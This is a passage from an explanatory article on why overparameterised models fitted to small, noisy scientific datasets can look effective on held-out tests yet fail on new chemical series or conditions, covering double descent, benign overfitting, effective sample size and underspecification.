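# Why overparameterised models trained on small scientific datasets can give a false sense of efficacy

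## What does it mean for a model to work on scientific data?

Machine learning methods estimate a rule from examples. Scientists use them to predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, whether a patient has heart disease, or how a structure will deform under a load. Many of their models are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable numbers than training examples. An overparameterised model can reproduce a small dataset exactly and still predict well on cases the researchers held back. But even a model that does both can fail on the molecules, patients or physical conditions they built it for.

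Suppose a chemistry team wants molecules that block a certain protein and has measured 300 candidates. *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* (Landrum and Riniker, 2024) describes the two common kinds of measurement. IC50 is the concentration of a compound that cuts a biological response by half, and Ki is the equilibrium dissociation constant of the compound and the protein. Chemists usually work with the negative logarithm of Ki, called pKi, where an increase of one unit means tenfold stronger binding. Most public assays cover far fewer than 300 compounds. ChEMBL, a large open database, holds more than 85,000 IC50 assays, of which only 650 cover more than 100 compounds and 54 cover more than 500.

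### From measurements to a model

The team first turns each molecule into numbers. A common encoding, the fingerprint, is a row of 2,048 zeros and ones that mark which small structural fragments the molecule contains. The fingerprint is the input, *x*, and the measured pKi is the label or outcome, *y*. A simple model multiplies each of the 2,048 entries by a weight and adds up the results. These weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to fit the data. A loss function measures the mismatch between predictions and labels, often as the average squared difference, and training searches for parameter values that make the loss small. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, call this supervised learning because every training example comes with a label.

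The answers also contain errors. Statisticians write an answer as *y* = *f*\*(*x*) + ε, where *f*\*(*x*) is the average outcome for input *x* and ε is noise with variance σ². Landrum and Riniker estimated how large this noise is in practice by comparing IC50 values that two assays had reported for the same compound and protein. With minimal filtering, 64% of the pairs differed by more than 0.3 log units, about a factor of two, and 27% differed by more than a factor of ten. Strictly matching the assay conditions reduced those shares to 48% and 13% but discarded almost 99% of the data.

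A low loss on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that a model works. Wright and colleagues illustrate this with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree can keep splitting its data, in their case 270 heart patients, until every branch ends in a single patient. It then classifies all of them correctly but may do badly on new patients, a problem called overfitting.

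To detect overfitting, researchers divide their data into three parts using a rule called the split. They fit parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose between alternatives, such as a larger or smaller network. The best of several validation scores is partly due to luck, so they keep a test set for one final measurement. That measurement loses its meaning if there is leakage, which occurs when training or model selection uses information that would not be available for a new case.

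Three hundred molecules are too few to split comfortably into three sets, and cross-validation makes better use of them. The team divides the molecules into ten groups of 30, trains a model on nine groups, uses it to predict the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been predicted. Each prediction comes from a model trained without that molecule's label, and the cross-validation score is the average error over all 300. However, all 300 molecules come from one collection, so cross-validation cannot test the model on kinds of molecule that the collection lacks.

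### Why the number of parameters does not measure complexity

The simple model has 2,048 weights and 300 labels to fit. It is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than training examples. Unless some fingerprints are redundant, infinitely many settings of the weights fit all the labels exactly. Neural networks have far more parameters. The binding models in *Beyond Random Splits* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) each had between 0.62 and 2.09 million. They were trained on hundreds of thousands of measurements; with 300, the same networks would have roughly 2,000 to 7,000 parameters per label.

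An interpolating model reproduces every training label exactly, including the noise. Overparameterised models can interpolate, but penalising large weights or stopping training early may prevent this. Many functions can fit the training data exactly, and an interpolating model's prediction for a new molecule depends on which one the training procedure finds. That depends on the procedure's inductive bias, the assumptions by which a learning method prefers one function to another when both are consistent with the data. A regulariser is anything that restricts or ranks the functions a model may learn, and so makes the model less sensitive to noise.

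Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits a curve with a high-order polynomial, Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ʲ, and adds to the loss a penalty Σ γʲ*w*ⱼ², with γ greater than 1 so that the coefficients of higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, many polynomials pass through every point, but the straight line has the smallest penalty. Wilson compared a 2nd-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one and a penalised 15th-order one on three curve-fitting problems. Over 100 repetitions, the penalised version matched or outperformed the others at every training set size. The two 15th-order polynomials behaved quite differently despite having the same number of parameters. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, had already argued that what matters is how the parameters combine with the model's functional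 form. The penalty is still an assumption about the data, and it would make predictions worse where the true pattern needs large high-order terms.

Statistics has an older measure of complexity, the effective degrees of freedom, which Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, re-examine. It adds up how strongly each fitted value moves with its own label:

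$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)$$

Here *f̂* is the fitted model and *n* is the number of training examples. For ordinary least squares with *p* independent features, the measure equals *p*, the parameter count. For an interpolating model, each fitted value equals its label, so the measure is always *n*. In the chemistry example, it has a value of 300 for both a smooth interpolating model and a wildly oscillating one, because it only concerns error at the training inputs.

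### Four kinds of error

Training error compares the model's outputs with the labels that it was fitted to:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2$$

Now suppose the team measures the same 300 molecules again. The inputs stay as they were and the noise is new. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, calls this a fixed design, and the error against the fresh outcomes ỹ is the in-sample error:

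$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{in-sample}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

In a random design, both the molecule and its measurement are new, and both come from the source *P* that supplied the training data. This gives the in-distribution error:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{in-dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,y_0)\sim P}\big[\big(y_0-\hat f(x_0)\big)^2\big]$$

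Out-of-distribution error has the same form, but the new cases come from conditions *Q* that the training data do not represent, such as a chemical family that the team has never made:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{out-of-dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,y_0)\sim Q}\big[\big(y_0-\hat f(x_0)\big)^2\big]$$

An interpolating model has a training error of zero because it returns the label it was trained on. If the same input is measured again, the model's error is the difference between two independent noise terms, which has a variance of 2σ². Its in-sample error is therefore 2σ², while a perfect model, which returns *f*\*(*x*), would have an in-sample error of σ². If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, the interpolating model has an error of 0 in training and 0.5 on average on repeat measurements, compared with 0.25 for the perfect model. In this setting, exact fitting always doubles the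 unavoidable error, however many parameters the model has.

There is no such fixed answer for new molecules. Curth gives the example of a model that copies the label of the most similar training case. If the labels have no noise, its training and in-sample errors are both zero, but it still makes mistakes on new molecules because it copies the label of a different molecule. Other interpolating models, including some random forests and neural networks, are smoother at new inputs than at training inputs and can predict well. Double descent, a second fall in error as parameters are added beyond the point where the model fits the training data exactly, can appear on new inputs but never in the in-sample error.

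The generalisation gap is the difference between error on the training data and error on new cases. For an interpolating model, the gap is the error on the new cases, which depends on whether those cases come from *P* or *Q*.

### What papers report and what their claims need

A test set drawn at random from the researchers' own collection estimates in-distribution error, as does cross-validation with random groups. Studies often use both. *Machine Learning Tool for New Selective Serotonin and Serotonin–Norepinephrine Reuptake Inhibitors* trained its models with tenfold cross-validation on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining compounds. The score indicates how well the models would predict further compounds of the same kind. Drug discovery usually needs accurate predictions for different kinds of compounds, because a useful new inhibitor may well belong to a chemical series that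 the collection does not contain.

Chung and colleagues measured how much a model's error depends on the kind of new cases it is tested on. They assembled 718,800 compound–protein pairs and trained 12 model designs under several splits of the data. When the validation compounds had molecular scaffolds (core ring structures) absent from training, the average root-mean-square error was 0.950 pKi units, a typical miss of about ninefold in binding strength. The error was 1.299, about twentyfold, when the proteins were unfamiliar, and 1.321 when both compounds and proteins were unfamiliar. Researchers compare a new model with a baseline, which is a simpler or established method. A crude baseline that guesses the average pKi every time would have an error of roughly 1.52, the standard deviation of pKi values in the whole dataset. On the hardest split, the models' average error was only about 13%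 lower than that.

Work on protein–ligand scoring, which predicts binding from the structure of the protein and molecule together, provides similar evidence. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found a substantial gap between performance on a standard benchmark and performance on proteins held out of training, and suggests that some recent gains may reflect memorised data. Even a little data on the new protein narrowed the gap. This is encouraging for a team with 300 measurements on its own target, whose main risk is poor predictions for new kinds of molecule.

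A reported score gives a false sense of efficacy when people draw a broader conclusion from it than it supports, even if the score is correct. For example, an error of 0.95 on new scaffolds is a sound result for those scaffolds, but it becomes misleading when someone relies on it to rank compounds against a protein that was not in the model's training data.

### Two senses of generalisation

Specialists in the same area use "generalisation" to mean different things. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, uses it in the usual machine learning sense of accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution. *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan, 2026) argues that this sense is too weak for models of physical systems. For example, an engineer can measure a metal's stiffness, its Young's modulus,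 by stretching a small sample, then use that value in the equations of elasticity to design a bridge or a wing. The designer doesn't need to know how far the sample stretched, because the equations hold wherever their assumptions hold, for instance wherever deformations are small.

Rowan turns this into a condition. Around the training inputs lies a training region, the smallest convex region that contains most of them. A model generalises if its error stays within a tolerance *T* throughout a chosen region outside it:

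$$\big|f^*(x)-\hat f(x)\big|\le T \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the chosen region}$$

The modeller chooses both the tolerance and the region. Rowan limits the region because even the right equation's error can grow without bound as the inputs grow if a coefficient is slightly wrong.

The condition suits forces and temperatures better than it suits molecules. A fingerprint of 2,048 zeros and ones is a corner of a 2,048-dimensional cube, and no corner lies between other corners. Every molecule with a new fingerprint therefore falls outside the training region by the geometric test, even if it is a trivial variant of a known molecule. Chemists need a different notion of distance, such as a shared scaffold or the similarity of two fingerprints, to say where a model should work.

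In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) argue that a machine learning model is considered good if it performs well on held-out data, whereas a physical theory should also explain data in several domains and connect with other well-confirmed principles. Their example is Kepler's account of planetary orbits. The older Ptolemaic model predicted held-out observations equally well, but Kepler's prevailed because it fitted with heliocentrism and later with Newtonian gravity. Hogg and Villar exclude engineering questions, such as which protein sequences might help to treat diabetes, and the chemistry team's search for a protein blocker is closer to those. The team doesn't need a law of binding, but it does need accurate predictions for the molecules it plans to make next, and a random test set does not measure that accuracy.

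### What makes a dataset small

Scientific datasets are small for several reasons, not all of which show in the number of rows. Each label may require a laboratory assay or a long simulation. According to *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, sets of fewer than 100 molecules are common in early drug discovery. *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality* accepted only assays of 20 to 50 compounds as test sets, because smaller ones gave unstable scores and larger ones were unlikely to come from a single medicinal chemistry paper. The events being studied can also be rare. Lavie and colleagues mention particle decays so infrequent that a model has few examples of the signal, however much background the detector records.

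The least visible cause is repetition. A thousand rows from 20 patients contain less information than a thousand rows from a thousand patients, since measurements on one person resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that a dataset is worth. Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009), in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*, derive it by asking how many independent observations would estimate an average with the same precision. Suppose *n* rows fall into groups of *m*, and any two rows in a group have correlation *r*. Each row then brings its own variance plus *m* − 1 shared terms, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Hence:

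$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With 1,000 rows from 20 patients, *m* is 50.

| Correlation between rows of one patient | Effective sample size of the 1,000 rows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.019 | 518 |
| 0.1 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 39 |
| 1 | 20 |

The value 0.019 comes from a study of X-ray referrals by medical practices. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (Kerry and Bland, 1998) uses it to show that a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. With 50 referrals per practice, it nearly doubles the number of subjects a trial needs. More rows from the same patients help very little. At a correlation of 0.5, the 20 patients can never provide more information than 40 independent observations, even with a million rows each.

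The formula applies to averages and to the effects of traits that are constant within a patient, such as a genetic variant. Faes and colleagues show that correlation helps when estimating changes within a patient, because each person serves as their own comparison. At a correlation of 0.5, the same 1,000 rows give as much information as 2,000 independent rows about a trend that every patient shares. A model for new patients depends mostly on differences between people, so the formula's smaller figures are the better guide. In the chemistry example, the groups are laboratories and chemical series instead of patients.

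The effective size of a test set shrinks in the same way. A team that holds back four of the 20 patients can report a score on 200 rows, but if the model's errors on rows from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, that score is about as precise as one from eight independent cases.

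## Can a model that fits its training data perfectly still predict well?

A model can reproduce noisy training labels exactly and still predict well, provided that the inductive bias of its training method suits the data. No inductive bias suits all data. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, explain this through the "no free lunch" theorem. Take any learning method and give it *m* training examples with yes-or-no labels. There is always some source of data for which a perfect rule exists but the method's expected error rate is at least

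$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{m}{2|\mathcal X|}$$

where |𝒳| is the number of possible inputs. Pure guessing has an error rate of 1/2. With 300 molecules and fingerprints of 2,048 zeros and ones, |𝒳| is 2 to the power 2,048, so the bound is practically 1/2 as well. The theorem describes a worst case. In practice, molecules with similar structures often bind with similar strength, and a method that assumes this can do much better than guessing.

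### Bias and variance

Suppose the chemistry team could repeat its whole study many times, each time measuring 300 fresh molecules and training a new model. The models would give different predictions for the same new molecule. Bias is the gap between their average prediction and the true value *f*\*(*x*₀), and variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the sum of three terms:

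$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_0-\hat f(x_0))^2\big]=\big(f^*(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\hat f(x_0)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x_0)+\sigma^2$$

The last term is the noise in the new measurement, which no model can remove. The first two make up the excess error.

Textbooks describe a trade-off between bias and variance. A rigid model misses part of the true pattern, so its bias is high. A flexible model captures more of the pattern but also fits the noise in its training set, so its variance is high. As flexibility increases, error on new data first falls and then rises in a U shape, so the best model has intermediate flexibility.

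The trade-off between bias and variance does not always hold, even for very simple methods. Curth examined nearest-neighbour models, which average the labels of the *k* most similar training cases. Their variance is σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, so it is highest for the most flexible model, *k* = 1, which copies the label of the nearest case. This model has no bias at the training inputs but can have a large bias at a new input, whose nearest neighbour may lie well to one side of it. In a simulation with 100 training points and a known nonlinear formula, raising *k* from 1 to 10 reduced both bias and variance on new inputs. Intermediate values of *k* predicted best even when the labels contained no noise.

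### The second descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the U-shaped curve to models that fit their training data perfectly and named the result double descent. The peak between the two descents lies near the point where the model can only just fit every training label. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) point to related work from as early as 1989.

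Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. When the number of features *p* equals the number of examples *n*, usually only one setting of the weights fits every label. That setting has to fit the noise as well as the pattern, which may require very large weights. With more features, many settings fit, and some of them have small weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that a method can then spread the same fit over more features, which makes the weights smaller and the predictions less sensitive to noise. Adding features helps only if the training method finds a setting with small weights.

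### How gradient descent selects one exact fit

Put the training inputs into a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *p* columns, and the labels into a list *y*. A list of weights *b* fits exactly if *Xb* = *y*. If *p* is greater than *n* and the rows are independent, infinitely many choices of *b* do so. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure for neural networks, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For squared error, a step of size *t* is

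$$b_{k+1}=b_k+t\,X^\top(y-Xb_k)$$

If the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough, this procedure ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The argument has four steps:

1. The term *y* − *Xb*ₖ lists the current errors. Multiplying by *X*ᵀ weights each training input by its error and adds up the results, so every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs.
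2. Because the weights start at zero, they always remain such a sum. They have the form *b* = *X*ᵀ*a*, where *a* is a list of *n* numbers.
3. A list of this form fits exactly only if *XX*ᵀ*a* = *y*. With independent rows, this equation has one solution, which gives *b̂* = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹*y*.
4. Any other exact fit is *b̂* + *v*, where *Xv* = 0. This *v* is at right angles to every training input and therefore to *b̂*. By Pythagoras, the squared norm of *b̂* + *v* is ‖*b̂*‖² + ‖*v*‖², which is larger than ‖*b̂*‖².

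Training produces small weights because of the starting point and the update rule, without an added penalty on large ones. Researchers call this implicit regularisation. If training starts from other weights, the part of them at right angles to the training inputs remains unchanged in the final model.

A small norm can limit a model's capacity, which is its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Gerbelot and colleagues note that for linear classifiers with norm at most *B*, on suitably scaled data and with a standard loss, capacity is *B*² regardless of the number of features. Models with higher capacity need more examples to learn, so a model with a million small weights may need fewer examples than one with a hundred large weights.

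The minimum-norm solution also gives zero weight to any fragment that appears in no training molecule. That fragment then has no effect on the model's predictions for new molecules, even if it prevents binding altogether.

For neural networks, the argument holds only approximately and in special cases. Hastie and colleagues describe one such case, often called lazy training, in which a very wide network's weights barely move from their starting values and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Networks that learn their own features can behave differently.

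### Feature scaling

The fit chosen by the minimum-norm rule depends on the features' units. If a single training example has feature values 2 and 1 and a label of 5, the smallest weights that fit it are also 2 and 1, so the first feature contributes 4 to the prediction and the second contributes 1. If the second feature's units are changed so that its value becomes 10, the contributions become 0.19 and 4.81. The data contain the same information, but the first feature now contributes very little to the prediction. Ordinary least squares with fewer features than examples does not have this problem, because its weights adjust to the new units and its predictions stay the same.

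Lavie and colleagues use this effect to explain how a polynomial with too many terms can still give a sensible curve. They fit noisy samples of tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, on the interval from −1 to 1. Their features are the Legendre polynomials, one for each degree, which start with a constant, a straight line and a parabola and gain more wiggles as the degree rises. When the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, these features are uncorrelated, and the average square of the polynomial of degree *m* is 1/(2*m* + 1), so higher-degree features are smaller. The polynomial of degree 10 needs a weight of √21, or about 4.6, to contribute as much as a constant with weight 1. This adds 21 to the squared norm of the weights, compared with 1 for the constant.

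Gradient descent from zero therefore fits as much as it can with low-degree polynomials and uses high degrees mainly for what remains. The low degrees capture most of tanh, and the noise ends up in small wiggles. Wilson's penalty on higher powers has a similar effect, but the modeller states that preference explicitly, whereas here the preference for low degrees is built into the conventional definition of the polynomials, so a modeller could easily adopt it without noticing.

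Lavie and colleagues then varied the scaling, making the average square of each polynomial fall as *m*⁻ᵏ, and measured the total test error on three target functions. With fewer features than examples, the exponent *k* had no effect, but the number of features needed careful tuning. With more features than examples, almost any large number of features worked. The error depended on *k* instead, and a wide range of *k* values worked well. In these tests, *k* was therefore easier to choose than the number of features. It would be harder to choose for a target that oscillates rapidly, because much of the true pattern would depend on polynomials that the scaling makes the model use less.

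### A worked example

Hastie and colleagues derived exact formulas for a case in which scaling offers no help. Their isotropic features are independent and all have a variance of 1, so no direction stands out. The true relation is linear, *r*² is the sum of its squared weights, and *g* = *p*/*n* is the number of features per example. When *n* and *p* are both large, the excess error of the minimum-norm fit on new cases from the same distribution approaches

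$$\text{excess error}=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g<1\\[2ex] r^2\Big(1-\dfrac1g\Big)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & g>1\end{cases}$$

For *g* below 1, the error is all variance. For *g* above 1, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The bias arises because the fitted weights must lie in the *n*-dimensional space that the training inputs span, which on average contains only a share *n*/*p* = 1/*g* of the squared length of the true weights. The variance shrinks as the noise spreads over more weights.

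Let *r*² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, so the signal has four times the variance of the noise. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1.

| Features per example, *g* | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6.8 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

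In the second descent, the error falls steeply from 2.59 at *g* = 1.1 to 0.75 at *g* = 2, then rises towards 1 as *g* increases further. The error at *g* = 2 is the lowest for any interpolating model in this example, but it is three times the error at *g* = 0.5. An interpolating model beats the constant prediction of zero only if *g* is above 4/3.

The chemistry team has 2,048 weights and 300 labels, so its *g* is about 6.8. If its features were isotropic, its model would have an excess error of 0.90. A chart that started at the peak would show a 65% reduction in error, but the model would be only 10% better than one that ignored the molecules. Double descent is therefore a poor argument for a large model unless the chart also shows a trivial baseline and the best small model.

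The same formula implies that a team can make its model's predictions worse by collecting more data. Suppose the number of features stays at 300. With 150 examples, *g* is 2 and the excess error is 0.75. With 273 examples, *g* is about 1.1 and the error is 2.6, so almost doubling the data more than triples the error. With 600 examples, the error drops to 0.25.

An explicit penalty prevents this. Ridge regression adds λ‖*b*‖² to the average squared error, so it does not fit the training data exactly. Hastie and colleagues proved that, with isotropic features, ridge regression with the best λ outperforms the minimum-norm fit at every value of *g*. In this example the best λ is *g*σ²/*r*². At *g* = 1.1, using this λ cuts the excess error from 2.59 to about 0.43. At *g* = 6.8, it cuts the error only from 0.90 to 0.89, because the penalty controls noise, and nearly all the error there is bias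 from parts of the pattern that 300 examples do not reveal.

Large models do better when the features are related to each other and to the outcome. In another of Hastie and colleagues' cases, every feature is a noisy reading of the same few hidden variables, and the outcome depends on those variables. An infrared spectrum is roughly like this if it covers thousands of wavelengths but reflects the concentrations of a few compounds. Each extra feature then adds information about the hidden variables. For natural settings of the model, the error keeps falling as features are added past the interpolation threshold, and with very many features the best penalty is zero.

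### When fitting the noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which data allow a minimum-norm fit to interpolate noisy labels and still come close to the best possible predictions. The answer depends on the covariance of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Let *s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions, from strongest to weakest. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks, written here as ρ and *R*, for what remains after removing the *k* strongest directions:

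$$\rho_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i}{s_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}$$

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks simply count them. If a few dominate, both ranks are smaller. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which ρₖ is at least a constant multiple *b* of *n*. This number separates the strong directions from the weak ones. Up to constant factors, the noise in the training labels then adds

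$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the expected error. Overfitting is benign if three ratios all approach zero as *n* grows:

$$\frac{\rho_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0$$

The first condition requires the total variance to be small compared with *n* times the variance in the strongest direction, which limits how much the fit distorts the true pattern. The second requires few strong directions compared with the number of examples. The third requires far more weak directions than examples, with variances that are not too unequal. An interpolating model must fit the label noise, but under these conditions it spreads the noise thinly over directions that hardly affect predictions.

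Suppose 300 examples have 10 strong directions with a variance of 1 and 30,000 weak ones with a variance of 0.001. The three ratios are then 0.13, 0.03 and 0.01, if *b* is at most 100, so these data have roughly the right shape. Isotropic data never do, because ρ₀ and *R*₀ both equal *p*, and *p* can't be both much smaller and much larger than *n*.

Bartlett and colleagues also show that benign overfitting depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance, it requires the variances to shrink at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. It is much easier to achieve when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. In that case, a small amount of independent noise in every feature can provide the low-variance directions required by the theorem.

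It is an open question how often small, noisy scientific datasets meet these conditions. Bartlett and colleagues proved theorems but did not survey real datasets, and there are reasons to doubt that many qualify. The fingerprints in the chemistry example have at most 2,048 directions, only about seven times the number of molecules, so the third ratio cannot fall below 0.15. Common fragments also vary far more than rare ones, and these unequal variances raise the ratio. Gene-expression data may cover 20,000 genes in 100 patients, which is a more favourable ratio of variables to samples, but genes that work together also vary together, which reduces the effective rank.

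The conditions are hard to check as well. Three hundred molecules span at most 300 directions, so the team can't use the labelled data to measure the long tail of weak directions that determines whether the conditions hold. The team could estimate the tail from unlabelled molecules, since computing a fingerprint requires no assay. But the theorem leaves constants unspecified, and it assumes that the inputs are combinations of independent components, which is unlikely to be true of molecular fragments. Bartlett and colleagues add that their results do not apply directly to deep networks.

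### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many interpolating models fall between near-perfect and useless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by their error on new cases from the training distribution as the number of training examples grows without limit. For regression, overfitting is benign if the error approaches σ², the lowest possible error. It is tempered if the error settles at a finite value above σ², and catastrophic if the error grows without bound. Lavie and colleagues use "benign" more loosely, for any interpolating model that generalises very well.

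Mallinar and colleagues worked out when each category applies in kernel regression, which predicts by combining training labels according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. The kernel is the formula for similarity, and each kernel has its own list of variances along principal directions. If the *i*th variance shrinks as *i*⁻ᵃ, with *a* greater than 1, the error of the interpolating model approaches *a*σ². With the Laplace kernel, a common choice, *a* is 1 + 1/*d* for inputs with *d* dimensions, so the error is twice the minimum in one dimension and 10% above the minimum in ten dimensions. With the Gaussian kernel, which assumes much smoother functions, the variances shrink faster than any power and overfitting is catastrophic. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations matched it closely.

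Neural networks trained to fit their training data exactly showed tempered overfitting, in which noisy labels raise test error but don't make it grow without limit. In one experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. More flipped labels led to more test errors, and extra data did not remove the effect. In another experiment, they trained a small network on labels made of a constant value of 1 plus random noise. The network came close to the best possible error early on, got worse as it began to fit the noise, and then levelled off. Stopping at the right moment made overfitting nearly benign, so a team with noisy assays has good reason to stop training before the fit is exact.

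All three categories describe what happens with unlimited data, so they are only a rough guide to a study with 300 examples. Even the worst category can go unnoticed in a small dataset. When Mallinar and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel on inputs with more dimensions, the error began to diverge only at larger sample sizes. Such a method might look harmless in a pilot study and then get worse as the team adds data.

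### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that double descent does not break the classical rule, because the horizontal axis of the usual chart combines two ways of adding parameters. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' decision-tree experiments, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The original procedure first grew a single tree until it could split no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. Growing a tree makes it more flexible, whereas averaging trees makes their predictions smoother. When Curth and colleagues varied one of these at a time, each gave an ordinary curve with a single descent. They could move or remove the peak by switching from growing to averaging at a different point.

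A similar change occurs in linear regression when the number of features, *p*, exceeds the number of examples, *n*. Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm fit then gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on just *n* features, built from the principal directions of the training inputs. Adding raw features beyond *n* therefore does not increase the number of quantities fitted to the labels, but it changes the directions used to build the model, usually for the better. Curth and colleagues alternated between adding fitted directions and adding raw features, and produced test-error curves with several peaks, including some well away from *p* = *n*.

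They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. The models in question predict with a weighted sum of training labels, *f̂*(*x*₀) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*₀)*y*ᵢ. If the weights are fixed, label noise gives this sum a variance of σ²Σ*w*ᵢ², so the sum of squared weights measures sensitivity to noise. For a set of *m* new inputs, the effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x_j)^2$$

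With 300 training molecules, a model that copies the nearest molecule's label has 300 effective parameters, and one that averages the ten nearest labels has 30. Curth and colleagues studied trees, boosting and linear regression. In all three, the effective parameter count measured on new inputs stopped rising where the test error began its second descent. When they plotted error against this count, the double descent curves became U-shaped. Their 2023 analysis did not cover deep networks, but Curth reports that later work extended the measure to them.

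The measure is useful because it requires new inputs but no new labels. However, a low count only means that a model has low sensitivity to noise, which can happen because the model misses most of the pattern. In the isotropic example, the effective number of parameters above the threshold is *n*/(*g* − 1), so the chemistry team's 2,048 weights would count as only about 50, but the excess error would still be 0.90.

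At the training inputs, every interpolating model has the same effective count, *n*, and the same in-sample error, 2σ². If two models both fit the 300 labels exactly, the team cannot rank them by their fit or by repeating the 300 assays, so it must test them on other molecules. Curth points out that in-sample error matters when the same inputs come up again, for example when a study records age only as "under 65" or "65 and over" and many patients have identical entries.

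### Why these results apply only within the training distribution

Every favourable result so far concerns in-distribution error. In linear regression, the excess error on new cases is

$$(\hat b-\beta)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat b-\beta)$$

where β is the list of true weights and Σ is the covariance of the inputs. A mistake in the weights costs little if the inputs hardly vary in that direction. Benign overfitting depends on this, because it leaves the noise in the weights and relies on new inputs not to bring it out.

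In the example with 30,000 weak directions, the noise the model has fitted along those directions adds about 0.01σ² to its error on new cases from the same source. If cases from another source had a thousand times the variance along those directions, the same weights would add about 10σ². The model would still fit its training labels exactly, and a test set from the original source would not reveal the larger error.

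In theory, therefore, a model that fits noisy data exactly can still predict well for new cases from the same source if the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and only a little in very many others, and if the true pattern depends mainly on those few directions. The theory does not show that the model will predict well for a chemical series that the training data do not represent.

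## Why can a model fail under new conditions after passing a held-out test?

A held-out test can be free of leakage and large enough to give a precise score, and the model may still fail in use. The test cases come from the same source as the training cases, so the score depends only on how the model handles inputs of that kind. Many different models can earn the same score there and disagree elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return any of a large set of models whose in-distribution errors are all close to the best achievable:

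$$\mathcal F^*=\big\{f:\ \mathrm{err}_{\text{in-dist}}(f)\le \text{lowest achievable error}+\delta\big\}$$

Here δ is a difference too small to matter. Some models in this set may work under new conditions and others may not. If researchers choose a model only by its held-out score, incidental choices, such as the random starting weights, determine which one they get.

Overparameterised models are especially prone to underspecification because they can fit the training data exactly in many ways. But underspecification concerns error on new cases as well as training cases, and it can affect a model with only two parameters.

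### A pendulum with small swings

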